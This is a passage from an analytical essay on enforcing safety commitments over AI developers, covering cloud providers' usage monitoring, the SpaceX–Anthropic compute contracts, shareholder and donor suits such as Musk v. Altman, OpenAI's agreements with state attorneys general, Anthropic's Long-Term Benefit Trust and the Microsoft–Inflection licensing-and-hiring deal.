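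An AI developer can set rules for a cloud provider's customers more easily than it can see whether they follow them. In its 2025 documentation for Bedrock, the AWS service that offers Claude and other models, Amazon told customers that the models' developers could not see prompts, answers or logs. Amazon ran automated checks for abuse itself. A criminal using Claude through Bedrock would thus be subject to Anthropic's rules, but Amazon would do the monitoring. Anthropic could ask Amazon to investigate and cut off the account, but it would first need a reason to suspect the account.

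That gap has grown along with the sales. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes. Some of those buyers may use services that Anthropic can monitor directly, so the share from buyers it cannot monitor is probably smaller than 48%.

A customer that loses access at one cloud may also move to another. Claude is available on AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, according to an Anthropic funding announcement carried by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Unless the clouds report suspensions to Anthropic or to each other, the same user could open an account on each in turn. A good pass-through term would require the cloud to tell the developer promptly when it suspends anyone for dangerous misuse, with enough detail to recognise the customer elsewhere.

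In its prospectus, Anthropic estimated that customers that had violated its usage policy supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of about $33 billion. Strict enforcement would therefore cost revenue for both the developer and any cloud that takes a fee on the same sales. The figure is a poor measure of danger, because the policy covers spam as well as weapons and a customer that broke a rule once may have spent most of its money on lawful work.

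### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew services from Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency. This is the clearest recent case of a large cloud company enforcing its policy against a powerful customer. On 6 August, The Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, had reported that the unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Much of the material was in a data centre in the Netherlands.

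Microsoft said that its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians, and it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, and that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft continued its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity.

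Microsoft learned of the breach from The Guardian's reporting, not from its own monitoring. That May, after months of employee protests, the company had announced that an earlier review found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Smith explained that the investigators did not read the customer's content, because Microsoft had promised not to, and instead used the company's own business records, such as accounts, emails and storage figures. He thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments.

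The enforcement worked once outsiders supplied the missing facts. The records were enough to confirm a specific allegation, but apparently nobody at Microsoft had treated them as a warning, even though the surveillance project had been running on Azure since 2022. Similarly, billing data might let a cloud provider confirm a whistleblower's claim that a developer had secretly trained a large model, but it would rarely give the provider reason to suspect this in the first place.

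The suspension was also slow, coming 50 days after the article. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of publication and planned to transfer it to AWS, so it apparently kept the recordings despite losing Azure. In 50 days, a cluster the size of Colossus 1 could complete almost four training runs of 10²⁶ operations, and a developer could copy a finished model much faster than an army could move millions of recordings.

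Still, Microsoft gave up some revenue and angered a government, which is more than sceptics of acceptable use policies would have predicted. Publicity and pressure from employees were probably major reasons. The sums were also small for Microsoft compared with the $44.9 billion or more that Anthropic has promised it.

### "Actions that harm humanity"

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity at Colossus 1. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, then wrote on X that his company could take the capacity back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026) noted in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that the announcement did not mention this condition and that it was unclear whether the contract contained it.

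It is still unclear whether SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic contain the condition about harm to humanity that Musk described in his post. SpaceX did not file the agreements. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SEC staff asked why on 29 May. SpaceX replied that they were ordinary commercial contracts on which its business did not substantially depend, because it could easily find other customers for the capacity and because either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic's exhibits don't include the agreements either. The passages that Cape Fear Advisors quotes from both companies' filings describe fees, capacity and the right to leave, but don't mention harm to humanity. Musk's post is therefore the only public evidence for the condition. He may have been describing a real clause, loosely paraphrasing an ordinary acceptable use policy, or just saying that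 SpaceX could leave.

If the clause exists in those words, it is badly drafted, because "harm humanity" could cover a model that helps to start an epidemic or one that gives political answers Musk dislikes. No outsider could verify that the condition had been met. SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models, would presumably decide that itself.

The filings are much more informative about the term of the deal, which has changed several times:

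- SpaceX's first public prospectus, on 20 May, gave a fee of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) added up to nearly $45 billion. Either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice.
- On 28 May Musk called the arrangement a 180-day lease. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* treated this as a contradiction of the three-year account.
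- SpaceX then amended the prospectus to add an initial period of three months before anyone could give notice, as robonomics, in *SpaceX*, showed by comparing the two versions.
- In October, Anthropic reported new and amended agreements worth up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, expected in December. Neither side can cancel until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. After that, the 90-day exit returns.

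Musk's description is fairly consistent with the amended prospectus, because three months plus 90 days' notice comes to about 180 days. The three-year figure was the most Anthropic might pay, while both companies had committed to a minimum of six months.

SpaceX can end the deal for any reason on 90 days' notice, and it told the SEC that either company could do so "without adverse contractual consequences". If it wanted the chips back because it believed Claude was dangerous, it could give notice without proving anything, and courts generally enforce such clauses without examining the motive. Arguing over what harms humanity would only add cost and delay. SpaceX could also give notice because it wanted to train Grok, a possibility Musk mentioned when he wrote that "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back".

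The harm condition would still matter in two situations. The first is an emergency, such as a model attacking power stations, when 90 days' notice would be far too long to wait. The second is the few weeks until January, during which neither company can give notice under either agreement. Until then, SpaceX could reclaim the capacity only if Anthropic breached the contract or another clause allowed it. Musk's condition, if it is in the contract, might be such a clause.

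Whether SpaceX would use either right depends partly on money. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, relays a Bloomberg report that Anthropic is the unnamed "Customer B" behind 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion. At the full rate, SpaceX would lose around $9.3 billion a quarter by leaving, unless it found new tenants, which it told the SEC it could do easily. The threat to leave is believable if chips remain scarce, but if they become plentiful, SpaceX will need Anthropic's rent and will probably be less strict about harm to humanity.

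Musk's attitude towards Anthropic also matters. Three months before the deal, he had called the company "evil" and "misanthropic". Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years and attributed the remaining doubt to Musk: "It's less about the actual provision; it's more just about who's running the provision." A safety right that depends on one person's mood could go unused in a real emergency or become an excuse in a commercial dispute.

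A better clause would let SpaceX suspend training capacity within 24 hours if a regulator or an agreed evaluator found a specified danger. It would also bar SpaceX from using the freed chips for its own models during the suspension, so that it gained nothing from disabling a rival. SpaceX has already agreed to similarly precise terms for delivery delays. According to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, if SpaceX failed to supply Google with the promised chips by 30 September, Google could, after a one-month grace period, terminate the deal or take fewer chips for a lower fee.

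### At least $276.2 billion, used or not

Anthropic's contracts with the three big clouds are almost the reverse of the SpaceX deal. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033. If it spends too little with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference (a "true-up"). Sean calculates that the three minimums together average about $34 billion a year. Anthropic can end each contract if the supplier commits a material breach and does not fix it, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed* (2026). Anthropic can also drop any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

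These spending commitments seem at first to make a provider more willing to suspend service. Amazon would lose little by cutting Anthropic off for a month, since Anthropic would still have to meet the minimum through other spending or pay the shortfall. Under AWS's standard terms, a suspended customer also remains responsible for the fees it incurs.

That reasoning holds only if the suspension is clearly justified. Suppose Amazon switches off a training cluster because it believes a new model is dangerous, and Anthropic disagrees. Anthropic could claim that Amazon had broken its promise to supply capacity. If Amazon did not restore the service and a court later agreed with Anthropic, Amazon could lose whatever remained of its $110 billion. The full amount is about 19% of the cloud revenue that Amazon's customers have contracted for but not yet used. If the rule for suspending service were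 as vague as "serious harm", a cautious lawyer would advise Amazon to wait. Amazon also owns a large stake in Anthropic, so a suspension would hurt its own investment.

The same clouds also run Claude for hospitals, banks and governments, so cutting off all of Anthropic's capacity would harm customers who had done nothing wrong. Suspending only one training cluster would avoid this, but the contract would have to identify the cluster and let the provider suspend it separately. These terms are easier to arrange at signing than in a crisis.

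The commitments affect Anthropic's freedom to slow down by making lower revenue more damaging. They don't oblige it to train or release any particular model, and if it delayed a new model for safety reasons, it could use the idle chips to serve existing customers or for safety research. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's computing costs fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue a year later, mainly because sales grew faster than the cost of capacity it had already booked. If sales shrank, computing costs would rise as a share of revenue.

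In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, or 58 cents for each dollar of revenue. If a delayed release had reduced revenue by a fifth and the computing bill had stayed the same, it would have spent 73 cents per dollar. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, and the delay would have increased that loss to roughly $4 billion, assuming no other costs fell with sales.

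Anthropic could afford a pause of a few months. It expected to pay $69.8 billion on all its computing commitments in the year from October 2026, a little over half of the cash and short-term investments it held before its share offering. But its managers would have to explain a $4 billion loss to new public shareholders while paying for machines they were not fully using. A pause of several years would be much harder to afford.

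The SpaceX contracts are the easiest for Anthropic to abandon if it ever wants to slow down, since it could exit both by the end of May 2027. It probably pays more for that flexibility. Anthropic disclosed that the $5 billion of computing power it bought under short-term commitments in the third quarter cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. A developer can pay for the option to pause, but most of Anthropic's commitments don't include it.

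The parties could write a cheaper option into a long contract. If an evaluator named in the contract reported a specified danger and the developer delayed the model in response, the developer could move part of that year's minimum spending to the end of the term. The cloud company would receive the same total later, perhaps with interest. To prevent abuse, the developer would have to leave the postponed capacity unused or let the provider resell it. Amazon or Google might accept such a clause fairly readily while chips are scarce, because they could rent the machines to someone else.

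### Cloud companies as the regulator's intermediaries

Lennart Heim and co-authors (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that governments should give cloud companies a formal part in regulating AI, much as they make banks check for money laundering. A few providers supply most of the computing power for advanced models, so a regulator can reach many developers through them. The paper describes four roles:

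1. Securing the data centres and the models inside them against theft.
2. Keeping records of which customers use large amounts of computing power.
3. Verifying what customers tell the regulator, for instance by comparing a developer's stated training run with the provider's meters.
4. Enforcing the rules by limiting or suspending service when a customer breaks them.

The authors believe that providers can do much of this with information they already have. Billing records and technical measurements can show roughly how much computing a customer has used and whether it was training a model or running one. Their main example was the 2023 executive order, under which the US government began to plan reporting duties for providers with foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the example's legal framework but did not affect the technical argument.

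Privacy is the objection the authors take most seriously. Companies keep their most valuable secrets in the cloud, and a provider that inspected customers' files for dangerous models could also look at a competitor's research or give a government its critics' files. Limiting the checks to usage totals and traffic patterns reduces this risk, though even those would let Amazon or Google learn when a rival was about to finish a large model. In the Microsoft case, the company kept its promise not to read its customer's files and could still confirm the main allegation, which supports the authors' view that limited records can be enough.

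Those records also have gaps. The amount of computing power a developer uses indicates how capable its model might be, but not how careful the developer is. Someone who removes the safeguards from an existing model needs very little computing power and would look like an ordinary customer. Developers are also starting to lease chips directly, as Anthropic does from Broadcom, and in some of those arrangements no cloud company can measure their usage. Cloud records are still useful, just as money-laundering rules are worth having even though banks have a comparable problem with cash. But a regulator that relied only on cloud companies would miss an increasing share of the industry.

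Some critics worry more about private power. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) predicts that "the control of the physical stack" will determine the future of AI, and SpaceX hopes to be among those in control. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all develop models that compete with their customers', so a right to disconnect a dangerous rival is valuable to them even if the rival is harmless. Parler's users had no say in AWS's decision, and the people whose calls Unit 8200 recorded had no say in whether Microsoft acted.

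This objection is strong against Musk's condition but much weaker against what Heim and his co-authors propose, because under their scheme public rules would define the violation. A provider acting on a regulator's order would have less room to choose which developers to cut off, and the developer could appeal to a court. The order would also solve Amazon's problem with the $110 billion, because commercial contracts normally excuse a supplier that stops when the law requires it, so Anthropic would struggle to call the suspension a breach.

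## Who can enforce a safety promise

Regulators enforce public rules, but usually only the party that received a promise in a private deal can enforce it, and that party must prove both the promise and the breach. It may also choose not to act. OpenAI brought no known claim when Microsoft used GPT-4 early in India, and an investor whose stake has quadrupled has little reason to bring one. The value of the promise therefore depends on how likely it is that someone else can act when that party doesn't.

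### Shareholders and the 2% rule

Other shareholders normally can't sue over a covenant that the company gave to one investor, but they can sometimes sue the directors. In a public benefit corporation, the directors' most relevant duty is to balance profit against other interests. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, shareholders can sue over that duty only if together they own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough.

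Anthropic's listing therefore made such a suit much easier to bring. At the offering price, 2% of the company was worth roughly $22 billion, and $2 million bought about 24,100 shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million shares, so even a co-founder would fall slightly short of 2% alone. The section counts shares rather than votes, so Amazon and Google could apparently sue too.

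OpenAI was still private when Musk's case against it came to trial. Musk's side valued the business at $800 billion, which made a 2% stake worth $16 billion. Only the foundation and a few large investors could have met the 2% test, and the investors had the most to gain from an early release.

A shareholder who passes the threshold will still probably lose. Delaware law protects a director's balancing decision if the director was informed and had no personal conflict, unless no sensible person would have approved the decision. It would probably protect a board that read an alarming evaluation, discussed it for an afternoon and released the model anyway, but would be less likely to protect one that never asked for an evaluation.

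The hospitals in the earlier example could not use this route, because the public purpose does not create a duty from directors to outsiders. Buying $2 million of shares after the attack would not help, since a shareholder who sues on a company's behalf must normally have owned shares when the directors made the decision. Nobody appears to have brought a balancing suit against an AI company.

The duty also lasts only as long as the company keeps that legal form. CNBC reported in 2025 that Musk's AI company, xAI, had given up its status as a Nevada public benefit corporation by May 2024 without announcing it.

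Shareholders in a listed company have a separate claim under securities law for money they lost by relying on false statements about its precautions. This gives the company a reason to describe its safety work accurately. But the law protects buyers of shares from being misled, so a company that openly disclosed that it had skipped evaluations would face little risk of liability under it.

### Musk's $38 million

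*Musk v. Altman* might have settled whether a donor can enforce a condition he never put in a contract. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, when it was a non-profit laboratory. In February 2024 he sued in a California state court for breach of a "founding agreement", which OpenAI said did not exist. He withdrew that complaint in June and sued again in federal court in August. Musk has admitted no contract governed the money.

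Musk relied instead on the law of charitable trusts, under which a donor who gives property for a particular purpose can bind the charity to that purpose without a contract. He had to show that he gave the money for a definite purpose, that OpenAI accepted it on those terms, and that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then diverted it. He also claimed that they had unjustly enriched themselves. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI's business to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

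OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's donations came with no conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*, 2026). They also argued that his gifts were too unspecific to create a trust, and repeatedly noted that the non-profit's stake in the business was worth roughly $200 billion (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

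That figure is more than 5,000 times what Musk gave, although investors and other donors paid for most of the growth. It should satisfy a donor who wanted the charity to be rich, but not one who wanted a non-profit laboratory to keep control of AGI, and safety conditions are nearly always of the second kind. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had treated the existence of a trust as a close question in March 2025, when she refused to block the restructuring before trial.

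Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach, which required him to prove that Microsoft knew OpenAI was breaking a trust and gave it substantial help. This part of the case had the widest consequences for investment deals. If courts accepted such claims, an investor would have to find out what a developer had already promised to others before paying it to restructure. SoftBank would have had a strong reason to do so, because it had conditioned up to $20 billion on OpenAI's restructuring.

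The jury did not decide any of these questions. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, it found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Daily Journal's *Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders* (2026) reported that Microsoft was not held liable either. Musk had wanted damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

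So the case has not settled whether emails and public statements of purpose can turn a donation into a trust, whether OpenAI broke one, or what an investor must know before it can be held liable too. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would have difficulty winning. Appeals courts are reluctant to overturn a jury's finding about when someone learned something, and even if Musk won on the deadline, he would probably get only another trial.

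The deadline for suing makes any promise about a company's mission hard to enforce, because companies tend to abandon a mission in small steps. OpenAI created its for-profit arm and took Microsoft's first billion in 2019. Musk made his last contribution in 2020 and sued four years later, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late* (2026). A donor who sues at the first step looks petty and may be unable to show harm, but waiting for the harm may mean missing the deadline. The pension fund in the Moelis case lost for much the same reason.

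A short gift agreement would have avoided most of this. It could have stated the gift's purpose, required OpenAI to report each year on how it was meeting that purpose, and sent any unspent money to another charity after a breach. Each report would have given Musk a dated statement to challenge. The founders were eager for his money in 2015 and might well have signed. But the clause on unspent money would have covered only what was left of the $38 million, not the billions that came later.

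### What two attorneys general secured

Musk had to argue that he had the right to sue, which an attorney general seldom has to do over a charity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable trusts and the assets of charities that operate in the state. Neither attorney general has to act, and Bonta declined to join Musk's suit in 2025.

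Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, bargained with OpenAI instead. OpenAI had first proposed ending the non-profit's oversight of the business. After both offices objected, it kept the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in charge of a new public benefit corporation. In October 2025 the two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring, in return for commitments set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

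The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security matters, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. This rule is stricter than the ordinary duty to balance the two, and it is in the company's charter, which the company cannot change without the foundation's consent.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power. It can require precautions "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and must receive whatever the directors receive. This arrangement is close to the "second key" that Altman suggested to Musk in 2015.

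According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee must therefore spot a problem that management has missed or accepted. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law interviewed by Stokel-Walker, thinks the terms are stronger than earlier proposals, but said of those directors that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

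Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had fought the original plan, used its *November update* to welcome the rule about considering only the mission as a "critical foundational requirement". Both can be right, since Weissman was judging the non-profit's record and the coalition was judging the wording of the rule. A halted release would be stronger evidence of the non-profit's control, but OpenAI has not announced one.

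The committee's approval right over the company rests on a contract between the company and the foundation. Unlike DeepMind's agreement with Google, this contract protects the parent rather than the subsidiary. The attorney general is entitled to prompt copies of the contract and any material amendment, and to advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. An outsider with legal powers would therefore find out if the company and the foundation weakened the approval right.

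The foundation must also give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a reduction of its own rights. The office can hire experts to review the change at the foundation's expense. The notice requirement doesn't give the office a veto, but 21 days is long enough for a prepared office to ask a court for an order.

If OpenAI broke the terms, Bonta could go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which both sides accepted as the court for disputes. The memorandum sets no penalty, so he would probably ask for an order to comply, or use the wider powers over charities that he expressly kept. His promise not to object also depends on OpenAI having told him the truth. Only the two parties can rely on the memorandum, and it ends only if both agree in writing. Jennings has similar commitments from OpenAI, including notice of significant governance changes,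 but her published summary mentions neither a court nor a penalty.

Oversight of OpenAI has some gaps. The foundation controls the company only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up. Senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, but the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to report a theft of weights or send an evaluator's findings. Both attorneys general are elected, so a future one may also care less.

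Enforcement depends heavily on the attorney general's attention, as one small term shows. The attorneys general of California and Delaware both wanted a second foundation director, in addition to Kolter, to be off the company's board within a year. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who attends the company's board only as an observer. That appears to satisfy Delaware's term, but California's refers to a "current" director, which Christiano was not in 2025. If no other director has left the company's board, OpenAI may not have met the exact wording of California's term. Only Bonta, California's attorney general, could object, and he would have little reason to.

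None of this reaches Anthropic. It was founded as a business, so it has no parent charity for an attorney general to supervise.

### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic created its own overseer, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as "an independent body of five financially disinterested members". The trust owns a single Class T share, which has no economic value but generally lets the trustees elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors without having to prove a breach, a loss or anything else.

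Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors, though the founders helped select the first trustees. In late October 2026, one of the five seats was empty. The four trustees were Neil Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist.

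The trustees cannot stop a release themselves. According to Anthropic's prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They would have to persuade the directors to overrule the managers, or replace the directors with people who would. This could take a few days if everyone were ready, but trustees who meet occasionally and depend on the company for information are unlikely to be.

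The trust had the power to choose a majority of Anthropic's board, but an ordinary vacancy left it without one for months in 2026. One of its four seats fell empty in May and was still empty in October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. During that time, the trust's appointees held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could usually break a tie.

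loops read the charter that applied before the share offering and found one useful protection. Anthropic had to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. An investor's safety covenant would need the same kind of warning.

It is much less clear who can enforce or change the trust itself. Under the design that Anthropic and its lawyers described in 2023, the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders that have held enough of the company for long enough. Large enough supermajorities of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic did not give the percentages. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post written before the company went public, objected that the trust might therefore be unable to do anything shareholders disliked. Some readers feared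 that Amazon and Google could together reach the threshold.

The charter that loops examined gave shareholders no way to override the trust. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary share required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several share classes. Any override must therefore be in the trust agreement. Neither that agreement nor a related voting agreement was public in early October 2026.

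The new share classes change who could use an override. A single Class F share gives the founders 50.1% of the general vote. It counts in the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose, but not in the election of the trust's four. If the override counts votes, no coalition could reach even a simple majority without that share. If the threshold were two-thirds, the founders would need only about a third of the remaining votes to remove the trust's powers. If the override instead counts shares by ownership, Amazon and Google matter a great deal even without votes. This difference is a good reason for Anthropic to publish the wording.

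The founders' power has limits too. When most of them can't agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. They lose these votes once the company that holds them has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. After that, the board would divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Outsiders would then need longer to replace the shareholder-elected directors.

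Employees have Class E shares, which vote only on certain protections. These shares look more like a way to block changes to the structure than a way to overrule the trustees. Employees might use them to defend the trust, but most also own ordinary shares, and OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the board in 2023.

Anthropic has planned for the Class T share disappearing or passing to someone who doesn't support its mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. They would then be subject to the ordinary balancing duty, which shareholders with $2 million of stock can try to enforce.

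### Can the public enforce a deal?

In Delaware, an outsider suing to enforce a contract as an intended beneficiary must show that the parties meant to benefit it, either as a gift or to settle an existing obligation, and that this benefit was a material part of the contract's purpose. California courts similarly ask whether benefiting the outsider was a motivating purpose and whether letting the outsider sue fits the contract's aims.

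The public would nearly always fail these tests. A promise to have models evaluated before release helps everyone who might suffer an attack, but the investor's lawyers would say it was meant to protect the investment. Commercial contracts also usually deny rights to anyone who didn't sign. No member of the public appears to have enforced a deal between AI companies in this way.

A company's contract with a government isn't much easier for outsiders to enforce. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), a county that ran health clinics sued drug makers for charging them more than the price ceilings in the makers' agreements with the federal government. The US Supreme Court ruled that the clinics could not sue as beneficiaries of those agreements, because private suits would have bypassed the government's own enforcement. A Californian who tried to enforce Bonta's memorandum would face the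 same objection, and the memorandum also has a clause that confines it to its two parties.

The parties can avoid all of this by naming the outsider. The covenant drafted earlier could have a seventh clause: "Each Listed Evaluator may enforce clauses 1 and 2 by court order, but may not claim damages, and no one may amend this section without its consent." The bar on damages would make the right less tempting to abuse. English law already gives a named outsider some protection against amendment, since the parties normally can't remove its right once the outsider has told them that it accepts the right or has relied on it.

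An evaluator that depends on the developer's fees would hesitate to sue, though, so a research charity or public institute with its own income would be a better choice. The Yeovil hospital that stopped its DeepMind contract from passing to Google did not need to rely on a public-interest argument, because it had signed the contract itself.

### Durability, speed and secrecy

| Route | How long it lasts | How fast it works | What outsiders can see |
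|---|---|---|---|
| Private covenant | Until the parties waive or amend it; on standard terms, until a share offering | Days, if notice comes before the release | Usually nothing |
| Shareholder suit over balancing | While the company stays a public benefit corporation | Months or years | The court file |
| Donor's suit | While the charity holds the gift, subject to a deadline for suing | 21 months from Musk's federal complaint to the verdict | The court file |
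| California's terms for OpenAI | Until both sides end them in writing | 21 days' notice of structural changes; immediate if the safety committee halts a release | The terms, but not the meetings |
| Anthropic's trust | No expiry date, but shareholders may be able to change it | As fast as trustees can replace directors and the directors can act | The board powers, but not the full rules for changing the trust |
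| Named outside beneficiary | As long as the contract requires its consent to changes | As fast as the covenant, if it also receives notice | Whatever the contract lets it disclose |

The covenant is the least durable of these mechanisms and the most secret, because two companies can end it privately. Its advantage is that an investor with 15 business days' notice of a release learns of it before donors, ordinary shareholders and probably the attorney general. OpenAI's safety committee may also know early, but its members answer to the foundation, whose wealth depends on the company.

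A public enforcer such as Bonta would have no allocation of shares to protect and could go to court without proving a loss, but he would first have to learn of the danger. The fourth clause of the drafted covenant lets the investor pass incident reports to a public authority, but it would help only if the investor chose to use it. Requiring the developer to send each report to the investor and the authority at the same time would be better. This would take almost no extra work, and the investor could still forgive the breach but could not hide it.

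## Licensing a start-up's technology and hiring its staff

A start-up can lose most of its staff in a few weeks through a licensing-and-hiring deal, also called a reverse acquihire. It keeps its name, customers and public promises, but many of the people responsible for keeping those promises now work for the other company. A duty to report incidents has little effect if the people who would notice them have left.

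### Why the buyer leaves the company behind

In the 2010s, large technology companies often bought small ones mainly to get their engineers, in deals known as acquihires. The buyer took the whole company, including its contracts. *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) explains that in a licensing-and-hiring deal, the existing owners keep all or most of the start-up's shares. The larger company can usually skip the filing and waiting period that US merger law requires for a large purchase, so it gets the engineers much sooner.

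According to Hutchinson, a larger company that mainly wants a start-up's engineers still pays a licence fee in order to buy off the start-up's investors. If the founders simply resigned, the investors would own shares in an empty company and might sue the founders and directors for neglecting their duties. The fee gives the start-up money to pass on to investors and lets its directors describe the deal as an ordinary sale of rights.

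A company may license a start-up's technology without much interest in using it. If it doesn't plan to run the start-up's models, it has little reason to ask how safe they are. After Google paid $2.7 billion in its deal with the chatbot company Character.AI, people who worked on AI at Google told The Wall Street Journal that they didn't know what Google would do with the technology.

### Microsoft and Inflection, step by step

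Inflection's main product was Pi, a free chatbot designed as a companion. Microsoft had already invested in the company and given it a line of credit. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the UK, later published a redacted account of what the two companies agreed in March 2024.

Microsoft first offered jobs to Inflection's staff. Most of the 70 employees accepted, including the chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and the chief scientist, Karén Simonyan. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's Hiring of Certain Former Employees of Inflection* (2024), Microsoft argued that each person had individually chosen to resign and that the deal did not depend on a minimum number accepting.

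Microsoft then paid $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the date of the agreement. Inflection still owned the technology and could license it to others. Microsoft told the CMA that it needed the licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit.

Inflection and its shareholders waived any claims against Microsoft over the hiring in exchange for about another $30 million. An investor with a covenant requiring Inflection to keep a safety team would have wanted to object to the hiring. Depending on its wording, such a waiver could therefore cancel a safety promise even if it doesn't mention safety.

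Inflection used the money, along with cash it already had, to pay its investors $1.10 or $1.50 for each dollar they had put in, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*. Hutchinson cites an estimate that the $1.50 rate applied to a $225 million round and the $1.10 rate to a $1.3 billion round. Paying both rounds in full would have cost about $1.77 billion, nearly three times what Microsoft paid. Either Inflection had a lot of unspent cash or some investors received less than those figures imply. In both cases, the payments would have left less money for the company's other needs, including safety work.

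Inflection named a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day of the announcement, and shifted to selling to businesses. Microsoft increased the line of credit and loosened the limits on how Inflection could spend it. It also promised that some of the engineers it had just hired would help Inflection's new staff during a transition period, because the new staff needed them. In August 2024, Inflection limited how many messages Pi's free users could send, to reduce the strain on its chips, and let them export their data.

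### Four more deals

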